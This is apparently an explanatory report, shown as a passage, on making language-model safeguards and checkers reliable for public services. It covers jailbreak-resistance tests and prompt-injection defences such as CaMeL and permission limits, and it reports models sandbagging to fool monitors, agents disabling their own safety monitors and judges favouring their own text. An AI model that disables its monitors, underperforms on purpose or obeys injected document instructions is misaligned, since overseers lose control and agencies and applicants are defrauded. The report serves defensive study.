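Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word doesn't stop an answer. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one of Google's open models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate checking model.

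In the finished system, the probe monitors every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The final score combines the scores from both, with slightly more weight on the probe's. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites several other studies in which probes ran as a first check before a model that needs more compute.

The table compares the four designs. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

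| Design | Attempts | Serious flaws found | Live traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last design clearly uses less computation than the first. It is less certain that it is more robust, because so few flaws were found. If the two designs were equally easy to defeat, a gap at least this favourable to the newer one would still appear about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the prizes and the questions partway through the series. None of the paid attackers found a universal jailbreak against the third design, but experts working outside the prize programme did, with substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues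 say that no defence is perfectly robust.

Even so, one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts is far below the sceptic's one in 1,000. At the lower rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 0.5% chance of finding a serious flaw.

An agency can't apply this number to its own checks. Anthropic's attackers needed an approach that worked on most of the questions, whereas a fraudster may need only one wrong verdict. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, so a classifier can be strict about it without refusing many legitimate requests, but a forged lease looks much like a real one. The protection also took a well-funded company more than a year to build. Attackers spent 1,736 hours on the 2026 system, and the check on subsidy letters is unlikely to get that much testing before launch.

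### How much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard

Outside testers have measured the same progress by how much effort it takes to defeat safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) works with leading companies to test theirs. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and covering two years of testing, AISI said its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined, but the effort required had risen steeply. For requests about biological weapons, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading system and more than 7 hours to defeat another released six months later. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

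The progress is concentrated in a few kinds of misuse and a few companies. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the head of the AISI team that attacks models, reports that jailbreaking took about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some companies protect their models much better than others. Openly downloadable models are especially hard to protect, because anyone running one can switch off the added monitors and the developer can't repair copies people already have.

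A more capable model isn't necessarily safer, either. AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attack, and found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The amount of work a company had put into its defences mattered most. An agency that upgrades its checker to a more capable model may get fewer accidental errors but no extra protection from users who try to deceive it.

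In May 2026, AISI's team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but The Decoder reported that AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. This problem is common because each test result applies to one version, and companies change their systems often. AISI also announced in February 2026 that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert effort may become a less useful measure.

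The research nonprofit FAR.AI measures the attacker's cost in money instead. It ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated what someone using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the figure at $58 for the weakest model. The testers found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI warns that these figures assume a low-effort attacker and that an expert would find more ways in.

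Knowing the price of an attack lets an agency compare it with what the attacker could gain. Nobody would spend $14,000 to get one $200 subsidy, but a gang with several hundred false claims might. At $58, even a single false claim would be profitable.

### Limiting the number of attempts

An agency can't do much about the quality of a checker it buys, but it can limit how many times each person may try to get past it. Suppose the subsidy service sends a case to an official once the check has stopped three messages from the same account. An attacker with a 0.1% chance per attempt then has about a 0.3% chance of success before the official takes over. To make the 1,000 attempts in the sceptic's example, the attacker would need more than 330 accounts.

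Whether that is an obstacle depends on how easily people can open accounts. For an anonymous chatbot, it may be a minor nuisance. The subsidy service confirms each applicant's identity first, so opening 330 accounts would require 330 stolen or borrowed identities. This gives public services an advantage over most commercial chatbots, as long as they check identity before running the learned checker.

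The service can also look for patterns across conversations. OpenAI has automated systems that do this to find unsafe behaviour that no single message would reveal. The NCSC post recommends recording enough to spot suspicious activity, including failed requests to other software. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so their failed attempts can give the agency an early warning.

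These measures also catch some honest people. If a check wrongly stops 1% of legitimate messages at random, about one in a thousand people who send 20 messages will have three stopped. In practice the errors cluster, so someone who writes in a dialect the check handles badly, or who is trying to report violence at home, could reach the limit in one sitting. The third stop should therefore refer the person to an official rather than close the account.

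OpenAI accepted a similar trade-off when it released GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's safeguards against hacking stop roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that this causes friction for legitimate users. OpenAI lets these users retry a stopped request on a less capable model. A benefits office cannot offer a lesser version of a subsidy, so it has to let people take a stopped request to a member of staff.

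What the service tells applicants also affects how quickly an attacker can learn to get past the checker. If a rejected applicant sees a suspicion score of 0.72, and then 0.68 after a small change, they can tell that the change helped and try more like it. The agency should keep the score in its own log. It still owes applicants a reason, but an official can say that the dates on a lease don't match without disclosing the score.

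Limits work only on attempts that the agency can see. Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard, for instance, so if an agency uses it unchanged, an attacker can test attacks on their own copy before sending anything to the service.

### When the checked model misleads the check

The checker often examines text written by another model, and that model can also mislead it. In the simplest case, a person hides an instruction in a lease. The instruction may influence the model that drafts the decision, and the draft may then pass the instruction on to the checker.

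A model might also check badly on purpose without an outside attacker. AISI found that models can deliberately do badly on a test when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. In more than 2,700 records of past tests, it found no sign of models doing so unprompted, although in a few cases a model noticed that it was being tested and behaved differently. AISI's monitor could read only what the models wrote, so it might have missed cases where the text didn't show that a model was doing badly on purpose.

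AI agents have more opportunity to interfere, because they can change software as well as write text. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to evade monitoring. In either case, an agency can protect itself by running the check under an account that the agent has no permission to change, and by raising an alarm whenever the expected verdicts stop arriving.

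Another defence is to use probes that read a model's internal activations, which may reveal misbehaviour that its text does not show. AISI tested this on models it had induced to underperform. With small models, probes stayed accurate as the tasks became harder, while monitors that read only the text got worse. With a larger model on a more complex task, both became less accurate. AISI suggests that monitors may struggle to tell deliberate failure from honest mistakes, which are more common on hard tasks.

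Anthropic has built tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable text, and it uses them in monitors on its live systems. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), judged that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Because this judgement comes from within the company that uses the tools, agencies have good reason not to make them their main safeguard.

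Most agencies couldn't build such a monitor. An agency that rents a model over the internet normally receives the model's text but not its activations, so it depends on whatever monitoring the supplier provides. To use its own probe, it would have to run an open model on its own machines, and it would then lose the supplier's other defences.

A monitor's measured accuracy depends on the attacks used to test it. In November 2026 AISI published a case study showing how the choice of attack strategy can make a monitor look more reliable than it is. An agency told that a monitor catches 99% of attacks should ask who chose the attacks, and whether they knew how the monitor worked and were trying to beat it.

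## Whether a second model is an independent check

An agency that doubts its checker can ask another model to check the checker. This invites the regress objection:

1. An agency shouldn't act on a learned model's output until something has checked it, because any learned model can be wrong.
2. A learned checker's verdict is itself a learned model's output.
3. So the agency shouldn't act on the verdict until something has checked that too.
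4. If the next checker is also a learned model, it needs a checker as well, and so on without end.

The steps follow from one another, so relying on a learned checker requires weakening the first step. That is easy if the agency only wants fewer errors. Officials make mistakes too, and no ministry keeps adding supervisors indefinitely to catch them. A checker that halves wrong payments is useful even if nothing checks it. But the agency still needs to know how much each extra model reduces errors, which depends on whether that model catches the previous one's mistakes.

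### When judging is easier than producing

A checker can be more reliable than the model it checks if its task is easier. Most people need half an hour to solve a hard sudoku but only a minute or two to check a finished grid. Similarly, confirming that a letter gives the farm's size correctly is easier than writing the letter. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports experiments in which language models usually did better at choosing among several answers than at producing one.

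In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this kind of checking helps, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and 80% of the answers a checker accepts are correct, the gain is 10 percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different family of models and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Checking helped most on maths and logic problems.

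Models that solved the problems better were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family. Lu and colleagues suggest that some recent models gain little from checking themselves afterward because they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models, but only 1–2% of answers from the older Llama 3 models.

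Checking an answer is no easier than writing it when both require the same knowledge, as with GOV.UK Chat's wrong answer about the gift of a house. A checker can also be too weak for the job. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test based on difficult maths, Claude Sonnet 4 couldn't identify the errors in stronger models' answers. Agencies will often use a checker weaker than the model it checks, because they want one cheap enough to run on every message.

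### Where the chain of checks can stop

The regress also ends if one check in the chain is something other than a learned model, such as a fixed rule, a trusted record or a person who reads a sample of cases. For example, if code refuses any payment above the scheme's limit, nobody needs another model to check whether a payment exceeds that limit.

A rule can give the wrong result if the record it relies on is out of date. If the registry still lists a field that the farmer sold last year, a model that compares the letter with the registry will approve the wrong area.

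Human sampling is good at measuring common faults, such as the one answer in ten that fell short in GOV.UK Chat's pilots, but it rarely finds uncommon ones. In the earlier example of a million messages a month, about one passed message in 20,000 was bad. An official who read 1,000 passed messages at random would have only a 5% chance of finding any of them. Officials would probably find more errors per hour if they instead read only the cases on which two checks disagree, but they would never see the bad messages that both checks had passed.

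### How often two checks both miss

A second check can be useful without being better than the first, as long as it fails on different cases. Suppose two checks each miss a share *p* of the messages they should stop, and a share *m* gets past both. If their errors are independent, *m* is p². If they miss exactly the same messages, *m* is *p*. The correlation *r* shows where the pair falls between these two, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones:

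r = (m − p²) / (p − p²)

Rearranging this gives the share that both miss:

m = p² + r × p(1 − p)

If each check misses 5% of the messages that the service should stop, and their errors are independent, both miss the same 0.25%, or 2 to 3 of every 1,000. If the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0.5, both miss about 2.6%, or 26 of every 1,000. The second check still helps, because one check alone would miss 50. But an agency that multiplied the two miss rates would expect about a tenth of the misses it gets.

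The formula assumes that both checks receive the same message, but in a real service one check may alter what the next one receives. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven safeguards separately and then together. Wherever the data were good enough to tell, more attacks got through the full set than expected from the separate results.

### Why separately written programs fail together

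Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program for the same task, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method's supporters assumed the versions would fail independently.

The best-known test of that assumption dates from 1986. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran them all on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

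Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so using two universities didn't prevent the problem. In one such fault, programmers testing whether three points lie on a straight line checked for an angle of zero but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts.

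Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one fairly small program. They concluded that extra versions may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that the versions are useless.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen when programmers never communicate. Some cases are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on case *x*. The average of θ(x) over all cases is the average failure rate, *p*. For two programs chosen at random, the chance that both fail on *x* is θ(x)², and averaging this over all cases gives:

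P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty varies between cases. Failures are independent only if this variance is zero, which means every case is equally hard.

The same reasoning applies to checks. Suppose 900 of 1,000 bad messages are so obvious that any check would catch them, and the other 100 are so subtle that each check has an even chance of missing them. Each check misses 50 messages on average, or 5% of the total. About 25 get past both checks, nearly the same as with a correlation of 0.5. This happens even if the two checks have no code or training data in common.

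Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many versions would have to vote to bring a system's failure rate below one in a billion. With the pattern of difficulty they assumed, the system would need 17 versions, compared with five if the versions failed independently.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions built by different methods and shows that these are less likely to fail together than versions built by the same method. If the cases that are hard for one method are no harder than average for the other, the extra term in the probability of joint failure disappears.

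*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents came from several companies and wrote in three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the agents made the same mistake about circles.

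Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares, but it still reduced failures. The average number fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Most of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times.

### Mistakes that language models share

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may find the same cases hard. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

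*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured the similarity of models' mistakes after removing the agreement expected by chance. Without this correction, similarity would be overstated, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. The paper found a similar trend, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. An agency that upgrades both its main model and its checker may therefore get fewer errors in total, but the checker may miss a larger share of them.

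Neither of these studies gives a correlation that fits directly into the formula above. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, does. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would be worth as much as the whole panel:

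n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With *k* = 9 models and *r* = 0.39, *n* is about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed on an answer, they were wrong 9% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%.

People often disagree about this task, so some answers counted as errors may be reasonable. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only about 2.7 votes.

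*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more broadly that whether models agree "too much" depends on how one expects independent models to behave, for instance whether they should find the same questions hard. It also depends on which models and questions the researcher includes. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for how alike models are. The criticism matters less to an agency, because a bad message that gets past both checks does the same harm whether the cause is shared training data or the difficulty of the message.

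More recent models have the same problem as the older ones in these studies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a cheaper kind of model that returns probabilities instead of text. Three recent language models judged the items behind 84 of Jev's most confident errors, and 96% of their verdicts repeated Jev's mistake, compared with the 50% expected if the models were independent. Human raters had disagreed about most of these items, which may explain part of the overlap.

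This is a problem for services that run a cheap check first and send only the uncertain cases to a stronger one. The cheap check's confident errors never reach the stronger check, which would probably repeat many of them anyway. In most of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, this arrangement cut costs by more than half. But when the second model was one of the three fast, cheaper ones, the arrangement was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single model.

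### Whether models favour their own writing

Besides sharing errors, models might be lenient towards their own text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every model in a medical test ranked its own answer more favourably than outside models did. Hiding the writer's identity removed only about 8% of the bias. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, models were slightly less likely to reject answers from their own family, after allowing for how strict each judge was and how good each writer was.

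Other results are less worrying. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text over other models' text. It also summarises earlier studies in which much of the apparent bias disappeared once researchers accounted for quality. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are right. In one of those studies, 20 models judged pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's.

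Some models probably favour their own text on some tasks, usually by a modest amount. Using a different model as the checker may not remove this bias entirely. Goel and colleagues found that models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of those from a more capable Llama model. In a public service, a checker with this bias would miss a larger share of the problems in drafts written by models similar to it.

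### Grading a checker with another model

To measure how often its checker errs, an agency needs to know the right verdicts. A strong model can decide them faster than paid reviewers can, but the agency will then count any error that model shares with the checker as a correct verdict.

Suppose there are 1,000 messages that the service should stop. The checker misses 50 of them and the grader wrongly labels 50 acceptable, with 26 messages in both groups. The grader marks the other 950 as bad, and the checker missed 24 of those, so the checker's miss rate appears to be 2.5% when it is really 5%. If the two models' errors had been independent, the estimate would have been about 5%.

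Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used models to mark other models' answers. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, particularly those from the same company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones. The researchers recommend using questions with known answers to adjust the results for each pair of models. An agency could do this by having people label a few hundred of its own messages, including many it knows are difficult.

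### Three possible second checks

The joint-miss formula gives a rough idea of what different second checks might add. In the table, the first check misses 50 of the 1,000 messages it should stop, or 5%, and each added model has the same miss rate.

| Second check | Correlation with the first | Messages missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 |
| The same model again | 0.68 | 35 |
| A model from another developer | 0.39 | 21 |
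| A non-model check that misses 40% | 0 (assumed) | 20 |
| A model with independent errors | 0 (hypothetical) | 2 or 3 |

The 0.68 comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), which compared separate runs of the same model on forecasting questions. The 0.39 is Kohli's average for models from different developers. Neither study tested safety checks, so an agency can use the table to compare options but should not use it to predict its own miss rate.

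Running the same model with a new prompt helps most when the new prompt contains a different question. GOV.UK Chat, which probably uses one model both to write answers and to check them, gives the checker a list of rules about unsuitable content. This check may well catch political rhetoric in an answer, but it is less likely to catch an error about a tax rule that the model misinterpreted. Rewording the question may do little. When Kohli reworded the instructions for all nine models, the correlation between the models hardly changed, and it rose to 0.46 when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

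A model from another developer is usually a better choice, but a model's developer is a poor predictor of how much its errors will differ from the first model's. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) points out that models from different sources can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods. Each of the three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel combined models from different developers. Claude and Gemini were the most similar, with a correlation of 0.60, while the least similar pair had a correlation of 0.16. In the example, the Claude and Gemini pair would miss 31 messages and the least similar pair would miss 10. An agency can run several candidates on the same labelled messages and count how many bad ones get past both its existing check and each candidate. The candidate with the lowest count may not be the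 most accurate on its own.

The non-model check in the table misses eight times as many bad messages as the model from another developer, yet it works just as well when paired with the first model, because their errors are unrelated. For the subsidy, a non-model check might compare the account number on a claim with the one in the farmer's identity record, and a persuasive letter wouldn't affect the result.

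A check that contains no AI may still not be independent of the model. It may rely on facts that a model extracted, and its programmer may misread an unclear policy in the same way the model does. Even a check whose errors are unrelated to the model's can add nothing on cases outside its scope. For example, comparing account numbers won't reveal that a farmer has exaggerated the size of the farm.

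### One check for many agencies

When many agencies call the same check, they all share its errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), citing earlier work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, describes these errors as perfectly correlated. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each organisation yet leave society worse off than separate, less consistent evaluators would.

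A shared check can do harm without increasing the total number of errors. Suppose three agencies each wrongly stop 1% of applicants. If they use separate checks with independent errors, about 3% of people who apply to all three are wrongly stopped at least once, but only one in a million is wrongly stopped every time. With a shared check that treats each person the same way everywhere, 1% are wrongly stopped by all three agencies and nobody else is wrongly stopped. Fewer people are affected, but those who are may lose their benefits, their tax refund and their licence at once.

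Kim and colleagues simulated something similar for hiring. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. Even though the firms used different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the rejections were mistakes.

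The different checks that agencies buy may therefore be less independent than the agencies think. Two products can also depend on the same underlying model, as LionGuard 2 and any other filter built on OpenAI's embeddings would. A fault in that model could affect both products at once.

A shared check also gives attackers a bigger reward, since a method that works against one agency will probably work against the others. But a central team can do much more testing than a small agency, notice when someone tries the same trick on several services, and fix a weakness for every agency at once. Twenty separate, poorly tested filters could easily let through more abuse than one good one.

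The central team can limit the damage from a bad update by trying it on one service first and keeping the old version ready. Agencies can keep some of their own checks for the steps where errors would do the most harm. The subsidy service could use the shared filter for every message but keep its payment limit in its own code. A faulty update might then let abusive messages through or stop legitimate ones, but it couldn't raise the amount the service pays.

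## Checks that follow fixed rules instead of a model's judgement

A payment limit is one fixed-rule check. Others range from a search for an @ sign to whole statutes written as software. But harder questions are more likely to need a learned model to prepare the facts before the rule can run.

### Patterns, formats and signatures

The simplest check searches a text for a pattern of characters, which is how GOV.UK Chat finds email addresses and card numbers. A format check does the reverse. It describes what the text must look like and rejects everything else. If the subsidy service asks a model for the size of a farm, a programmer can require the reply to match this pattern:

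```
^[0-9]+(\.[0-9]+)?$
```

The pattern accepts `4.8` but rejects `4.8, and mark this farm as eligible`. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests putting this kind of filter between a model that has read an untrusted document and a model that can act. A bare number cannot contain an instruction, although it may still be wrong.

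Some data formats have built-in error checks. International bank account numbers include two check digits calculated from the rest, so software can detect any single mistyped digit without contacting the bank, but it can't confirm that the account belongs to the farmer.

A digital signature is much stronger evidence. When the land registry issues a certificate, its software computes a fingerprint of the text and signs it with a secret key that only the registry holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the certificate came from the registry and that nobody has altered it since. Changing 6.2 hectares to 4.2 would make the signature invalid.

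A certificate with a valid signature can still be false, because the registry's record may be wrong or out of date. The service also has to check the certificate against a list of withdrawn ones and confirm that the applicant is the person named on the certificate. Many farmers have only a paper lease that a landlord signed in ink, which has no digital signature to check.

### Limits on what an agent may do

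An AI agent acts by calling functions in other software. A permission limit lists the functions it may call and the values it may pass to them, and ordinary code consults the list before every call. For an agent that handles subsidy applications, the list might look like this:

| Function | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read a land record | Only the current applicant's |
| Draft a letter | Always |
| Send a payment | Up to 200, to the account in the identity record |
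| Change an account number | Never |

A hidden instruction in a lease might persuade the agent to try changing the account number, but the call would fail.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested a system of this kind, called Progent, with a small open model. Hidden instructions succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent's limits and 4.2% with them. An attack written to get around Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This was one small test with one style of attack, and the researchers don't claim it is conclusive. They point out that developers have mostly tested such systems on fixed sets of attacks. Twelve defences that relied on training, prompting or filtering also looked strong on fixed sets, but attackers who knew how they worked beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

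Permission limits can't stop an attack that needs only permitted actions, and they work only if the list of permitted actions is right. In Progent, a language model writes that list. People find such rules difficult too. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025), people reviewing changes to access rules were 39% accurate on the hardest part, and 93% accurate with a tool that described which requests the rules would allow.

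The permitted actions can also depend on what has already happened. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a checker that tests each proposed call against a reviewed policy, trusted records and the agent's earlier actions. The agency could use such a rule to allow a payment only after an official had approved the claim. The guarantee holds only if the policy matches what the agency intended and the records are accurate.

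### Eligibility law written as code

Governments also write parts of the law as software, a practice called rules as code. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces it to New Zealand's Better Rules programme in 2018. In 2020, New South Wales translated into code its community gaming regulation, which covers games run by charities and businesses, and its consumer agency built a compliance tool on that code. According to *The Legislative Recipe* (2021), the code runs on OpenFisca, an open-source rules engine. Other software can send OpenFisca the facts of a case and get back the calculated result.

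Suppose the subsidy is only for farms under 5 hectares. The eligibility rule might be:

```
eligible = farm_hectares < 5
           and has_right_to_farm_land
           and not paid_this_season
```

Once the code has these three facts, nothing the farmer writes can change how it applies the rule. The code can also report which condition led to a refusal.

Real statutes are harder to encode because they add exceptions to general rules, sometimes many paragraphs later. *Catala* (2021) introduces a programming language designed for this. Each piece of code corresponds to a paragraph of the law, and a programmer can write an exception separately from the rule it modifies. The French public finance administration has used Catala for parts of its tax law.

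Code that applies the law can still get it wrong. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that researchers encoding French family benefits in Catala found a rule that OpenFisca's version had left out. An omission like that gives the same wrong answer to everyone it affects. The paper also finds that earlier projects generally tested their code against other code, a calculator or a single official outcome. Comparing two programs can miss an error if both teams misread the same paragraph of the law. The paper found no earlier project that used independent records of real outcomes across different versions of a law.

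### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Permission limits still let an agent choose among the permitted actions after it has read a stranger's document. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues propose a system called CaMeL that makes the choice beforehand:

1. A language model, the planner, reads the user's request but no untrusted documents, and writes a short program to carry out the request.
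2. Ordinary software runs the program.
3. When the program needs information from an untrusted document, a separate model, the reader, extracts it. The reader can't call other software.
4. The software labels each value with its source and with who may see it. Anything computed from that value inherits the label.
5. Before an important call, such as a payment, fixed rules examine the labels and allow or refuse it.

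For the subsidy, the program might be:

```
lease = fetch_lease(application)
size = reader("Farm size in hectares?", lease)
if size < 5:
    send_payment(registered_account, 200)
```

If the lease contains an instruction to send 2,000 to another account, the planner never receives it and the program has no step that makes the payment. But the reader receives the lease, and a different instruction could make it return 4.2 for a farm of 42 hectares. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the same limit in formal terms. An injection can't add a call to a fixed plan, but it can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses.

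The labels can prevent this fraud. Because `size` came from an untrusted lease, a strict rule would refuse any payment that depends on it. But the rule would also block every honest claim that relies on a lease.

The published tests show the same trade-off. AgentDojo is a standard set of 97 office, travel, messaging and banking tasks, with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. Narisetty and colleagues cite CaMeL's original result, in which it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded, but it used nearly three times as many tokens.

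Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks and got a much less favourable result. Without attacks, it completed 67% or 71% of the tasks, depending on the model, with the label rules off, but only 37.5% with them on. Every attack failed in the runs that finished with the rules on. The plan alone provided much of the protection, since in about two thirds of the task and attack combinations, the attack needed a step that the program would never contain.

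The tasks that such rules block are often ones where the agent has to read something and act on it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports this for FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. Its rules stopped the agent from scheduling a payment or updating a customer's details after reading a file that said to do so. FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for an ordinary agent, but successful attacks across the whole test fell from 152 to none.

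Garby and colleagues' own system can complete some of these tasks because its planner declares in advance which untrusted values it will accept. It completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file said to pay and the attacker had replaced the file, so no rule about where data comes from could distinguish the attack from the task.

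Plans also fail when the right next step depends on what the agent finds. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) counted only six such tasks in AgentDojo, so they built 60 more. In one kind of task, the agent reaches a checkout page with an instruction to log in first, which it must follow to finish the job. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of Li and colleagues' tasks with any model tested.

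The subsidy service is better suited to a fixed plan, because its steps are the same for every farmer. The agency can write the program itself, without a planner, and probably should, because these systems usually treat the user's request as trusted, and here the user is the applicant, who may be the attacker.

FIDES offers another compromise by letting the reader answer only yes or no. Costa and colleagues reason that such a small answer is unlikely to carry an attack. This is sensible when the danger is a hidden instruction, but a fraudster could still succeed with a false "yes" to a question such as whether the farm is under 5 hectares.

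### Testing answers against a policy in logic

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks are for a different job, testing whether a chatbot's answer follows from a written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe the process:

1. Language models translate the policy into variables, such as whether it is low season, and logical rules that connect them. People can review and correct the translation.
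2. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into the same variables three times.
3. A solver, which is a program that works out what follows from logical statements, compares the three translations. By default, all three must agree.
4. The solver tests the answer against the rules. The answer is "valid" if it must be true, "invalid" if it can't be, and "satisfiable" if it depends on something that nobody has mentioned.

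In the researchers' example, a senior asks whether $35.40 is enough to enter a park in low season. The ordinary senior price is $35.75 with tax, so the chatbot says no. But the park also sells discounted credits, which bring the total down to about $35.34. The solver found this, but two Claude models asked to check the chatbot's wrong answer accepted it as correct.

The "satisfiable" result would be useful to a service like GOV.UK Chat. Its answer about the winter fuel payment was right only if the pensioner had little other income, and a solver given the full rule could have identified the missing condition.

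Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". The researchers' figure of 99.4% measures something narrower. They took 563 pairs of questions and answers, about two thirds of them valid, and made most of the faulty ones by removing or changing conditions. They ran each pair three times:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Valid answers that the check approved | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) |
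| Faulty answers that it approved | 10 of 558 (1.8%) |
| Share of its approvals that were wrong | 10 of 179 (5.6%) |
| Share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals | 99.4% |

The last row shows what An and colleagues call soundness. A check that approved nothing would score 100% on it. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that were right, was 42.4%.

The researchers accept this because a service can revise an unapproved answer or pass it to a person. For comparison, a language model that judged each answer three times, and approved it only if all three verdicts agreed, approved 32.4% of the valid answers and 5.4% of the faulty ones. The logic check approved about half as many valid answers and a third as many faulty ones.

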